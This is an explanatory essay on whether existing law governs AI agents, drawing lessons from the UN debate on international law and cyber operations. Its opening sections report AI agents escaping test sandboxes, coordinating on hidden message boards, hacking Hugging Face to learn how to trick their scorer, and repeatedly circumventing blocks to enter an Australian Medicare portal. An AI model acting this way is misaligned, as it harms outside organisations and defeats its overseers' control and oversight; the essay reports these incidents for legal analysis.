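# Is existing law enough for AI agents? Lessons from the law of cyber operations

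## What does it mean to ask whether existing law covers AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. People use agents to write software, search the web, make purchases and test the security of computer systems. In June and July 2026, agents that the American company OpenAI was training and testing broke into an Australian government statistics portal and into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No one had told the agents to do so. The two intrusions made it urgent to settle whether existing laws cover what an AI agent does or whether legislatures and governments need to write new ones.

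States have debated a similar question about cyber operations, meaning the use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage others' systems, for more than two decades. Some wanted a new treaty, while others held that the general rules of international law, most of them older than the internet, already applied. That debate is the closest precedent for the debate about AI agents.

### How an agent works

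An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Other software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line, and the whole system runs in a loop. The model turns a goal into a plan and chooses a tool for the next step. The software carries out that step and feeds the result back to the model, which checks it against the goal and chooses again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or uses up the time and computing power its operator allowed.

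A plain chatbot has no such loop. It produces text, and nothing outside the conversation changes until a person acts on it. The distinction is less clear now that many chatbots run web searches, and the legally important factor is how many consequential steps a system takes before a human reviews them. A fixed script, such as a program that copies files every night, also acts without approval. But its author wrote every step, so anyone who reads the script can tell in advance what it will do, and if a website refuses its request, it stops or repeats the request. An agent can look for another way in. Its operator chose the goal but not the steps, and may learn of them only afterwards, if at all.

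### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems. In one test, ExploitGym, agents must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and in July 2026 they were supposed to have no access to the internet or contact with one another. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

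From 12 May, agents in training runs were leaving messages for one another on OpenAI's internal infrastructure, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage on 4 and 5 July did not know what it meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. OpenAI's timeline puts the main steps against Hugging Face on 10, 11 and 12 July. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

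METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, drawing on the same investigation, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

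The main steps of the attack on Hugging Face took three days, but the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own network until 19 July. METR and Redwood looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had defined the incident by those dates, and their agreement with the company did not cover the extent of the security damage. The fullest public account of that damage is OpenAI's own, prepared with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike.

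Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI did. It detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and on 21 July the company notified Hugging Face and publicly admitted its part. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the activity internally. That is true of the activity on its own network, but according to the later timeline, the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services.

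The same statement described the models as fixed on finding solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found something slightly different in the agents' written reasoning: the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, OpenAI reports, and the scorer did not run the extra check they were trying to get around, so the attack gained them nothing. The reasoning also contains passages that could matter to a prosecutor. One agent described the use of Hugging Face's systems as "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated over doing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", after which a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. No human at OpenAI read those words at the time, and it is far from clear whose knowledge, if anyone's, they are evidence of.

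### The intrusion into the Medicare portal

The task in the Australian case was far more ordinary. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, some of which are on a public website that the agency Services Australia runs about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks and reached files that were not open to the public.

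In a statement of 28 September, which Gibson (2026) quotes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, OpenAI said the agent had taken internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and acknowledged that it had also written files to the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened any patient's records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, quotes OpenAI's first notice to Services Australia, an email sent eighteen days before the statement, as reporting no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The later account is presumably more accurate, and the change suggests that the agency depended heavily on OpenAI to find out what had happened on the agency's own server.

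Published dates for the intrusion differ, mostly because of time zones. Albanese gave 18 June. Information Age puts the break-in at around four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion in mid-August. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, gives 11 August, and the tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Stone counts 84 days from break-in to warning: 54 before OpenAI noticed and 30 more before it told the Australian government. Measured in Australian time throughout, the total is just under 83 days.

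By any of these counts, OpenAI knew for about a month without telling the agency. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company said it wanted to investigate first and give a full account. The company has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's response. The Australian side also lost some time. Services Australia's staff first saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it that day to the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese made the matter public on 24 September, Australian time.

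OpenAI found the June intrusion only because the July attack prompted it to search its earlier training and testing records. The same search turned up activity at three other Australian bodies, and not all of it was hacking. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the information at the Victorian Department of Health should have been accessible. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that agents also read public data belonging to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, with no evidence of a compromise at the commission. Any rule against unauthorised access has to specify which of these acts it covers.

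The problem extends beyond one company. In July 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three unnamed organisations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

### Four possible answers

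According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Marles announced after the Medicare intrusion that a government taskforce would look into whether anyone had broken Australian law and whether current laws were fit for purpose. These questions are separate, because a law can cover an event and still deal with it badly. "Does existing law cover AI agents?" therefore has at least four possible answers.

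In one sense, existing law covers AI agents if officials and courts can apply it as written. If a man instructs an agent to break into a competitor's computers and steal a customer list, a prosecutor can charge him under an ordinary hacking offence, just as if he had used any other program, because using an agent doesn't change what he intended or did.

In other cases the words of the law can stay as they are, but someone with authority has to settle what they mean. For example, if a law punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without permission, a judge might have to decide whether a company accesses a computer when an agent it runs does so unprompted. Lawyers who favour technology-neutral interpretation, which means reading a general rule as covering a new technology unless the rule says otherwise, expect this method to solve most problems.

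Where interpreting a statute isn't enough, a legislature can amend it. Many countries already require a company to report a breach of its own systems. They could also require it to report, within a fixed number of days, when its agent gets into someone else's systems. Stone argues for roughly this kind of legal duty to disclose, and the month that OpenAI waited is the best evidence for it.

The most ambitious answer is a new regime, with rules and institutions made for AI. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, US senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which covers agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. Their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, keep auditable records and meet duties of care towards users. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill does not settle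 when an agent can bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Courts would have to answer both questions from older law. Australia had also begun work on new rules before its government knew of the Medicare intrusion. On 15 July 2026, its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet set up an Office of AI to design a national AI standard and put it into legislation.

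"Existing law" is made up of many rules, and the answer can differ from one to another. Someone could consistently think that negligence law handles AI agents well enough and that hacking offences need amendment.

### The layers of law

Within a country, the main division is between criminal and civil law. In a criminal case the state prosecutes and can punish. Most serious offences require both a forbidden act and a mental element, meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher rather than a lawyer, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that this is the difficulty with the Hugging Face attack, because the crime lies in knowingly hacking a website and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone. Albanese said his government would take urgent advice on whether any offences had occurred and whether to refer the case to the federal police.

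Civil law mainly provides compensation and court orders. The injured party usually brings the case, though public authorities can too, and must meet a lower standard of proof. Carelessness is often enough for liability. When Hall wrote about the Medicare case in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* in September 2026, no one had yet brought a court case over an autonomous intrusion of this sort. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack that November.

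Countries have no common legislature, so the law between them comes from other sources, including treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten, and it binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. To prove a customary rule, a lawyer has to show both state practice (what states do and say) and *opinio juris* (their belief that they act as they do because the law requires or permits it). For centuries, states respected the immunity of one another's diplomats as a matter of customary law, before they wrote the rules into a treaty in 1961. Heads of state also routinely send each other congratulations, but that habit is not customary law because none of them thinks the law requires it.

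Voluntary norms rank below both. In the cyber field, these are non-binding standards for state conduct that governments have agreed at the United Nations, for example that a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. A government that ignores a norm invites criticism and perhaps retaliation, but it does not break the law unless the same act also breaches a treaty or a customary rule.

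These international rules mostly bind states, not companies. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American businesses, so the July attack is mainly a matter for American criminal and civil law. The Medicare intrusion reached an Australian government server, but a private company ran the agent. Unless some rule connects the company's conduct to the United States, Australia has a grievance against OpenAI but no legal grievance against the US government.

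### Why cyber operations are the comparison

Cyber operations posed several of these difficulties before AI agents did. Both cross borders without anyone travelling, so the person who acts, the machine affected and the evidence may each fall under a different country's law. Both also run over cables, data centres and software that private companies own, and governments often cannot see what is happening there without the owners' help.

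They are also hard to trace. When Albanese announced the Medicare intrusion, a journalist asked whether a state was behind it. The answer was available because OpenAI had searched its own logs and come forward. Stone observes that AI companies hold almost all the evidence a victim needs in such a case. States seldom volunteer evidence of their own hacking, and if an AI company were less forthcoming or kept poor logs, a victim might have no more evidence than the target of a foreign intelligence service.

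Finally, states have never had a treaty specifically governing how they may use cyber operations against each other. The cybercrime treaties, beginning with the Council of Europe's 2001 convention, require governments to outlaw hacking by individuals and to help one another investigate it. Diplomats and scholars therefore had to work with general rules about sovereignty, force and responsibility that were not written for computers. Governments today have to start from the same rules to work out what international law requires of them when an AI agent breaks into a computer system abroad.

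The comparison with cyber operations is weakest when it comes to who chose the target. A person normally chooses the target of a cyber operation, even if investigators never identify that person. No one at OpenAI chose Hugging Face or Services Australia as a target. Rules that depend on what someone intended, directed or knew may therefore fit agents less well than they fit hackers, even if the rest of the cyber precedent applies well.

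## How did states agree that existing international law covers cyber operations?

The debate at the United Nations began in 1998, when Russia introduced a resolution on information technology and international security, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). The resolution asked governments for their views, including on whether to develop international principles for the security of information systems, but it created no rules. Russia wanted such principles and eventually a treaty, which the United States and its allies considered unnecessary.

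From 2004, a series of Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) did most of the work. These were committees of 15 to 25 people nominated by governments. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, explains that they usually studied a problem in private for a couple of years and produced a report only if every member agreed. The first group could not agree on a report, but the second produced a short one in 2010.

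The third group's fifteen members, who included experts from the United States, Russia and China, agreed in 2013 that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for digital technology. According to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter in a study of the later UN talks, the experts also accepted that state sovereignty, human rights and the law of state responsibility apply. The law of state responsibility determines when a state must answer for a breach. The experts also accepted some language on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states.

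The experts did not work out how any of these rules applied to a particular kind of operation, and they did not mention the law of armed conflict. They also wrote that states could develop additional norms over time, so governments that wanted new rules could still pursue them.

An expert group cannot bind anyone, and the General Assembly did not make the report a treaty by welcoming it. But if the law already applied, the experts did not need to create it. Their report matters as evidence that rival governments accepted that existing international law covers cyber operations.

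### The 2015 report and the eleven norms

The fourth group's 2015 report went further, listing principles that govern states' use of ICTs: sovereign equality, the peaceful settlement of disputes, the ban on the threat or use of force, respect for human rights, and non-intervention in other states' internal affairs.

The experts agreed on two subjects only by avoiding the usual terms. They noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction (the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters). These principles are the core of international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, but the report does not name that body of law. It also does not name self-defence, and refers instead to states' right to take measures "consistent with international law".

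The same report contains the eleven voluntary norms. Three of them ask states to refrain from something:

- knowingly allowing their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts, meaning breaches of international law, committed with ICTs;
- conducting or supporting operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, contrary to their international obligations;
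- harming another country's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyber incidents, or using their own teams to attack others.

The other eight norms are things states should do. States should cooperate to make ICTs more secure, and consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was behind it. They should help each other prosecute criminals and terrorists who use ICTs, and respect human rights online, including privacy. They should protect their own critical infrastructure and respond to requests for help from states whose critical infrastructure is under attack. They should also take reasonable steps to keep supply chains secure, and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

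Some of these norms are weaker than they look. The one on critical infrastructure covers only operations that already violate a state's international obligations, so a government that considers an operation lawful can also consider it compatible with the norm. Meyer, an adviser to the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, thinks states have often ignored the norms, citing the widespread planting of malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. A government might reply that malware it has not activated has not damaged anything.

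The General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus. In December 2020 Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet governance, wrote in CircleID's *International Law and Cyberspace* that all 193 UN members had confirmed in 2015 that international law applied in general. But he added that fundamental disagreements over how it applied overshadowed this agreement.

### The breakdown in 2017

The fifth group was supposed to settle some of those disagreements. It failed in June 2017, largely over one paragraph on self-defence, countermeasures and humanitarian law in its draft report. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may take against another state to make it stop breaking the law.

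Cuba and Russia publicly rejected the paragraph, and China reportedly did too. *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, published by the European Society of International Law, stresses that Cuba and Russia still accepted that international law applied to cyberspace. They objected to these three parts of it.

Cuba worried that if a cyber operation could count as an armed attack, a powerful state could accuse a weaker one of hacking and respond with military force. But to the American expert, Michele Markoff, governments that would not affirm these rules seemed to believe they could do as they liked in cyberspace.

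The Cuban objection is much stronger against some parts of the paragraph than others. Self-defence and countermeasures allow a state to do things that would otherwise be illegal, which is dangerous if the state has identified the wrong culprit. Humanitarian law, by contrast, mostly restricts what the parties to a war may do. Applying it to cyber operations would protect hospitals and civilians without giving anyone a new reason to start a war.

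### Two reports in 2021

After the failure, the General Assembly set up a sixth GGE, sponsored by the United States, and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), sponsored by Russia and open to all UN members. They worked in parallel from 2019 to 2021, and both reached consensus, which surprised many people.

The OEWG finished first, in March 2021. In their report, its members reaffirmed that international law applied, but added little detail and said nothing specific about humanitarian law. The chair put many of the contested points into a separate summary, under his own authority. The report was valuable because, for the first time, the whole UN membership had negotiated the text instead of endorsing what a small group had written.

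The GGE's report followed in May and covers more international law. The experts expanded on sovereignty, non-intervention, the use of force and state responsibility. They also named humanitarian law for the first time. They agreed that it applies only in armed conflict and that states needed to study how and when its principles apply to ICTs. They published a collection of national statements on the law as well. They did not say how much damage a cyber operation must do to count as a use of force, or settle whether an intrusion that damages nothing can violate sovereignty.

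### The working group's last four years

A second OEWG met from 2021 to 2025. Gronke and Steinbrecher count 44 states in the international law discussion at its first session and 73 at its eleventh and last. States also became more willing to discuss specifics. In 2025 a group of 21 countries, including Germany, Egypt, Viet Nam and Vanuatu, proposed text for the final report covering points where they saw views converging.

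The report that the working group adopted in July 2025 included little of this. The states reaffirmed that international law applies and noted that their views differed on sovereignty, state responsibility, due diligence and humanitarian law. The main addition to the legal section was a detailed list of training programmes and proposals for more.

The disagreements did not always follow the division between Russia and the West. Brazil, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wanted language on when a cyber operation becomes a use of force, but Israel and Russia resisted it. China and Cuba argued that including humanitarian law would encourage states to treat cyberspace as a battlefield. Brazil's delegate later answered that, by this logic, the existence of humanitarian law would legitimise the use of force.

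Because every state had a veto, the final report includes only what all of them would accept, so it is a poor guide to what most of them think.

### Who wanted a treaty, and why

Throughout these talks, Russia kept raising the idea of new rules. In 2011 it joined China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing an International Code of Conduct for Information Security, and in 2015 the four submitted a revised version with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The code was voluntary. States that subscribed would have promised not to use ICTs for aggression, but the 2011 version also asked them to cooperate in curbing information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability. Western governments saw this as a justification for censorship.

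Russia also wanted a binding treaty. It published a first outline in 2011 and brought an updated one to the second OEWG, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. Cuba joined them later, and China and Iran expressed support. In 2023 the working group acknowledged that states might develop additional binding obligations, "if appropriate".

Supporters mainly argue that ICTs differ from older technologies in ways that leave gaps in the law. Attackers can hide who they are, an operation can pass through several countries, and private companies own much of the infrastructure. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Cuba added in July 2026 that no impartial body exists to determine where an attack came from, and that states face no legal consequences for flouting voluntary norms. EU Cyber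 Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, says China also objects to small groups of countries developing interpretations of the law among themselves, without a universal consensus. A treaty would at least give every state a chance to negotiate the wording.

Iran argued at the same meeting that states must already believe existing law is insufficient, because they had just negotiated a UN convention against cybercrime. But that convention, like the earlier cybercrime treaties, is mainly about crimes by individuals, so it doesn't show that the rules on what states may do to each other are inadequate.

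Opponents of a treaty reply that the gaps are in states' understanding of the law. South Korea told the July 2026 meeting that existing law was sufficient and that states should concentrate on clarifying and enforcing it. The United States and France had earlier called talk of new rules premature. There was also deep distrust about what a treaty would contain. *A Brief Primer on International Law and Cyberspace* (Hollis, 2021) points out that even supporters of new rules disagree about their purpose. Some want to protect states from people, such as those who spread subversive speech online, while others want to protect people from states.

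Small countries had a more practical objection. The Pacific island state of Kiribati sent three people to the July meeting, and the official who would draft its national position on the law had many other duties. Its delegate said that three years of negotiating the cybercrime convention had used up nearly everything the delegation had, without making the country's networks any safer. Kiribati might support new rules one day, the delegate said, but it first wanted help to understand and apply the existing ones.

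Brazil, Egypt and the Philippines think states can work out how the existing rules apply and then write new ones if they find a real gap. This seems the most sensible position in principle, but it leaves open when the first stage would be finished.

Both camps have a stake in the outcome. *Taming the Lawless Void* (2020), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes states as favouring interpretations that deter attacks on them but leave them as many ways as possible to respond. A government with strong cyber forces has good reason to prefer flexible rules, while one that fears foreign media and political opposition has good reason to want a treaty on "information security".

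### The Tallinn Manuals

While diplomats argued about whether to name humanitarian law, a group of legal experts tried to write down the rules in detail. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Tallinn, Estonia, invited them to do this, and Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, led the project. The first *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, has 95 rules and deals mainly with war and the use of force. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017, has 154 rules and also covers peacetime operations, which are far more common.

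The experts had to agree on the wording of each rule, and used an accompanying commentary to explain it and record where they disagreed. They aimed to state the law as it was, without proposing improvements. The first group came mostly from Western countries. The second included members from China, Belarus, Japan and Thailand, and the Dutch government arranged for more than 50 states to comment on drafts.

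The manuals are not binding. The experts wrote in a personal capacity, and neither NATO nor its members adopted the result as policy. International courts may use the work of leading scholars to help identify the law, but only as a secondary source. The experts' agreement cannot make a rule law, so a rule in the manuals is correct only if it accurately describes a treaty or a custom that states accept.

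The manuals have had more influence than this suggests, because for years most governments said almost nothing about how they interpreted the law, and there was little else to consult. Kleinwächter called the second manual "something like the 'Cybersecurity Bible'", and Hollis wrote in 2021 that non-state experts like those behind the manuals had dominated the discussion.

Governments have used the manuals as a reference without accepting everything in them. The United Kingdom, for instance, disagrees with the experts about whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. Russian officials criticised the first manual as a step towards legitimising cyberwar.

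Some scholars also question whether work of this kind is as neutral as it appears. ESIL's *Cyber Insecurity and the Politics of International Law* treats lawyers' efforts to extend existing rules to cyberspace as political. It draws on the legal theorist Jean d'Aspremont, who thinks international lawyers like to manage new problems while denying that they are making law. The criticism has some force, because an expert who interprets a vague old rule for computers has to make choices that the states behind the rule never made.

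### The permanent mechanism in 2026

The second OEWG's clearest achievement was to agree on a successor, the Global Mechanism, which is the UN's first permanent forum on international cyber security. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July, under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN.

According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the mechanism runs in five-year cycles. States meet in annual plenaries and smaller thematic groups for four years and hold a review conference in the fifth. Decisions require consensus, so any state can still use the veto that weakened the earlier reports. States can also keep out companies, universities and campaign groups without giving a reason, and they blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants.

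The dispute over a treaty also continues. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from a Russian association for information security, reports that Russia's delegation pressed for legally binding agreements at the July meeting. The mechanism's mandate allows states to discuss whether the law has gaps and whether they need further obligations, but does not commit them to negotiating any.

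By early December 2026, the mechanism had not yet produced any new agreement on the law. Its two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, Australia and Egypt will lead the group on emerging threats and critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the group on training and other support.

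On 21 July, during the meeting, OpenAI admitted that its agents had a part in the Hugging Face attack, and delegates turned to international law the next morning. In the week's debate on threats, several governments said AI helps attackers work faster and find more vulnerabilities. EU Cyber Direct raises a different problem, that autonomous systems strain norms written for human-directed conduct. The new forum may be able to discuss this. López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva earlier that month, though some states don't want to hold the same AI discussion in both.

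### What the process achieved

These talks may affect international law well beyond cyberspace. Mohamed Helal, a law professor who worked on the African Union's common position on cyberspace, argued on the blog EJIL:Talk! in May 2025 that the debate is "recoding" international law. On this view, states that set out to apply old rules to a new technology may end up changing those rules.

This could happen with countermeasures. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether only the injured state may take them or whether other states may join in. In 2020 New Zealand said it was open to collective countermeasures against cyber operations, and Estonia took a similar view, while France rejected the idea. The same question arises in disputes about fishing or trade, so if enough governments accept collective countermeasures against cyber operations, it will be hard to explain why they should be illegal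 in those disputes.

This has limits. Israel argues that what states do in physical domains should not automatically determine the rules for cyberspace, and the same caution could apply to carrying rules from cyberspace into other domains. Brazil insists that a state does not accept another's legal claim merely by failing to protest. The number of states that have taken a position also depends on how they are counted. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published their own. The European Union's figure of more than 100 includes states covered by the joint positions of the EU and the African Union. A joint position is still evidence of what its members think, but it may hide differences between them.

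The UN process established that no government can credibly claim cyberspace is outside international law. Even Cuba and Iran, which want a treaty, told the July 2026 meeting that they did not dispute that international law applies there. States took fifteen years to get from Russia's resolution to the 2013 report, and their agreement has since survived the collapse of one set of talks and a sharp decline in relations between the major powers.

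The agreement is about states' use of ICTs, however, and no state was using the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Even for states, the agreement leaves out most of the detail. At the same meeting, Switzerland spoke for 33 countries that want to build on existing law and named five areas that still need discussion: sovereignty and intervention, state responsibility and due diligence, the use of force and self-defence, humanitarian law, and human rights. Those areas include almost every rule that the victim of a state's cyber operation might rely on.

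## Does law apply to a new technology unless it says otherwise?

Governments can agree that international law covers cyber operations without agreeing why. One possible reason is that states decided it should, which would mean they have to decide again about AI agents. Another is that general rules cover every technology unless states make an exception. If so, those rules already cover AI agents without a new decision.

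In *Drawing the Cyber Baseline*, Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias (2022) argue that every relevant rule of international law applies by default to states' use of information and communications technologies, and that anyone who claims an exception must prove it. This is an ambitious form of technology-neutral interpretation because they apply it to unwritten custom as well as to treaties.

### The case for default coverage

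Some legal rules bind every state but apply only to one place or activity. Ships, for instance, enjoy freedom of navigation on the high seas but not the same freedom in another country's coastal waters. This limit is evident from treaties and centuries of state practice. Other rules have no such limit. A state may not arrest another country's serving head of state, whether on a street or aboard a ship. Akande and colleagues conclude that any limit on a rule has to come from evidence about that rule, not from the novelty of a situation.

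Lawyers often call cyberspace a "domain", a word that comes largely from the law of war. One of the 1949 Geneva Conventions protects wounded soldiers on land, and another protects the wounded and shipwrecked at sea. But most of the rules that protect civilians apply wherever the fighting happens, so calling something a new domain has never been enough to exempt it from the general rules.

Custom is harder to extend than a treaty, because it has no text to interpret. Akande and colleagues think lawyers can nonetheless interpret a customary rule, or deduce a specific rule from a general one. They cite the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines. The judges relied on broader principles, including a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory against the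 rights of other states, rather than on examples of states warning each other about mines. Akande and colleagues admit that deduction doesn't always prove that a specific rule exists, but say it creates a strong presumption and reduces the amount of state practice needed to confirm it.

They also deny that cyberspace is a separate place. Its data is on machines in particular countries, and people there suffer when something goes wrong. In the SolarWinds operation of 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-monitoring program, and companies and government agencies around the world lost money as well as data. Some activists and scholars in the 1990s treated the internet as a world of its own, beyond the reach of governments, but William Gibson, the novelist who popularised the word "cyberspace" in the 1980s, later called it a buzzword that was "essentially meaningless".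 This part of the argument is a fallback, because if general rules apply in every domain, it doesn't matter whether cyberspace is one.

When trains, cars and telephones arrived, courts kept applying the ordinary law of contract, negligence and crime to the people who used them. Akande and colleagues think international law works the same way. They see a practical advantage in this, since a detailed treaty on a fast-changing technology would be hard to keep up to date. But they concede that the speed and reach of digital technology leave "loose ends" for states to resolve.

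Akande and colleagues turn last to the UN's voluntary norms. The British government has argued that if states describe due diligence as a non-binding norm, they have not yet made it a binding rule for cyberspace. Akande and colleagues reply that the UN reports expressly leave states' legal obligations unchanged. The norm on critical infrastructure also refers to those obligations, which would make no sense if it had replaced them. This answers only half of the British point, because a norm that leaves binding rules in place doesn't show that there was a binding rule to begin with.

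### What the Court decided about nuclear weapons

For judicial support, Akande and colleagues turn to a case about a very different technology, nuclear weapons. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits threatening or using them. The court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which has great authority but is not binding.

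The UN Charter's rules on force do not mention any particular weapon, so the judges held that they apply "regardless of the weapons employed". Humanitarian law was less straightforward because States had developed most of its principles before nuclear weapons existed, and did not address those weapons when they updated the law in 1949 and the 1970s. The judges accepted that nuclear weapons differ from conventional ones in kind as well as in degree, but held that humanitarian law still covers them because its humanitarian purpose extends to all forms of warfare and all weapons, including future ones.

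This supports the view that law covers new technology by default, but does not establish it for all of international law. The judges relied on the general wording of the Charter and the purpose of humanitarian law, and other rules may lack both. They also did not have to settle a dispute on the point, since none of the states taking part had argued that nuclear weapons were exempt because they were new. Judge Gilbert Guillaume had doubts about applying traditional humanitarian law to nuclear weapons, but deferred to the states' consensus.

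The opinion is just as useful for what the judges could not decide. Some states had objected that the Court would have to make new law. The International Court of Justice held that existing law did contain relevant rules, but it called whether it could give a complete answer "an entirely different question", and in the end it could not. The judges found, by eleven votes to three, that there was no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. They then split seven to seven on the central conclusion, which passed on the casting vote of the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. That conclusion was that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could not say whether this would be so in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

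The judges also disagreed about what that uncertainty meant. Guillaume thought that if the law gave no guidance, states remained free to act. Bedjaoui insisted that the opinion did not open the way to recognising nuclear weapons as lawful, and hoped states would correct the imperfections it had exposed in the law. Vice-President Stephen Schwebel, dissenting, complained that the Court had no opinion on the supreme issue of the age.

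A rule can apply to a technology without settling the most important case. Governments that say existing law applies to AI agents may well be right, but this tells a victim very little about whether anyone broke the law.

### The Israeli objection

In a speech at a US Naval War College event in December 2020, Schöndorf, Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, challenged the idea that existing law covers new technology by default. *Israel's perspective on Key Legal and Practical Issues* (Schöndorf, 2020) accepts that international law applies to cyberspace and that lawyers can interpret treaties there in the usual way. But Schöndorf argues that a customary rule that states formed on land, at sea or in the air "cannot be automatically presumed" to apply to cyber operations. In his view, lawyers should first check that the older practice is closely related to the cyber activity,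 and that states did not accept the rule as law for one domain only.

Schöndorf's clearest example is naval blockade, whose rules states developed over a long period with ships in mind. Nothing in cyberspace closely resembles that practice. The law of neutrality raises a subtler problem, because a lawyer could apply any of three different rules to data passing through a neutral country's cables. A country at war may not march troops across a neutral state's land, but its warships may pass through the neutral state's territorial waters, and each neutral state decides whether to let military aircraft through.

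An older case supports this caution. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, had to decide whether Turkey could prosecute a French officer after a French ship and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas. The judges looked for closely analogous precedents and set aside cases that involved only one ship.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The method of Akande and colleagues would also confine the law of naval blockade to the sea, because the practice behind it was about ships. The two sides differ over who has to prove their case when the evidence doesn't show whether a rule covers a new technology. Such evidence is often lacking, because the states that formed the older customs did not have computers in mind. Schöndorf would treat the lack of evidence as a reason for doubt. Akande and colleagues would apply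 the general rule until someone shows that states made an exception.

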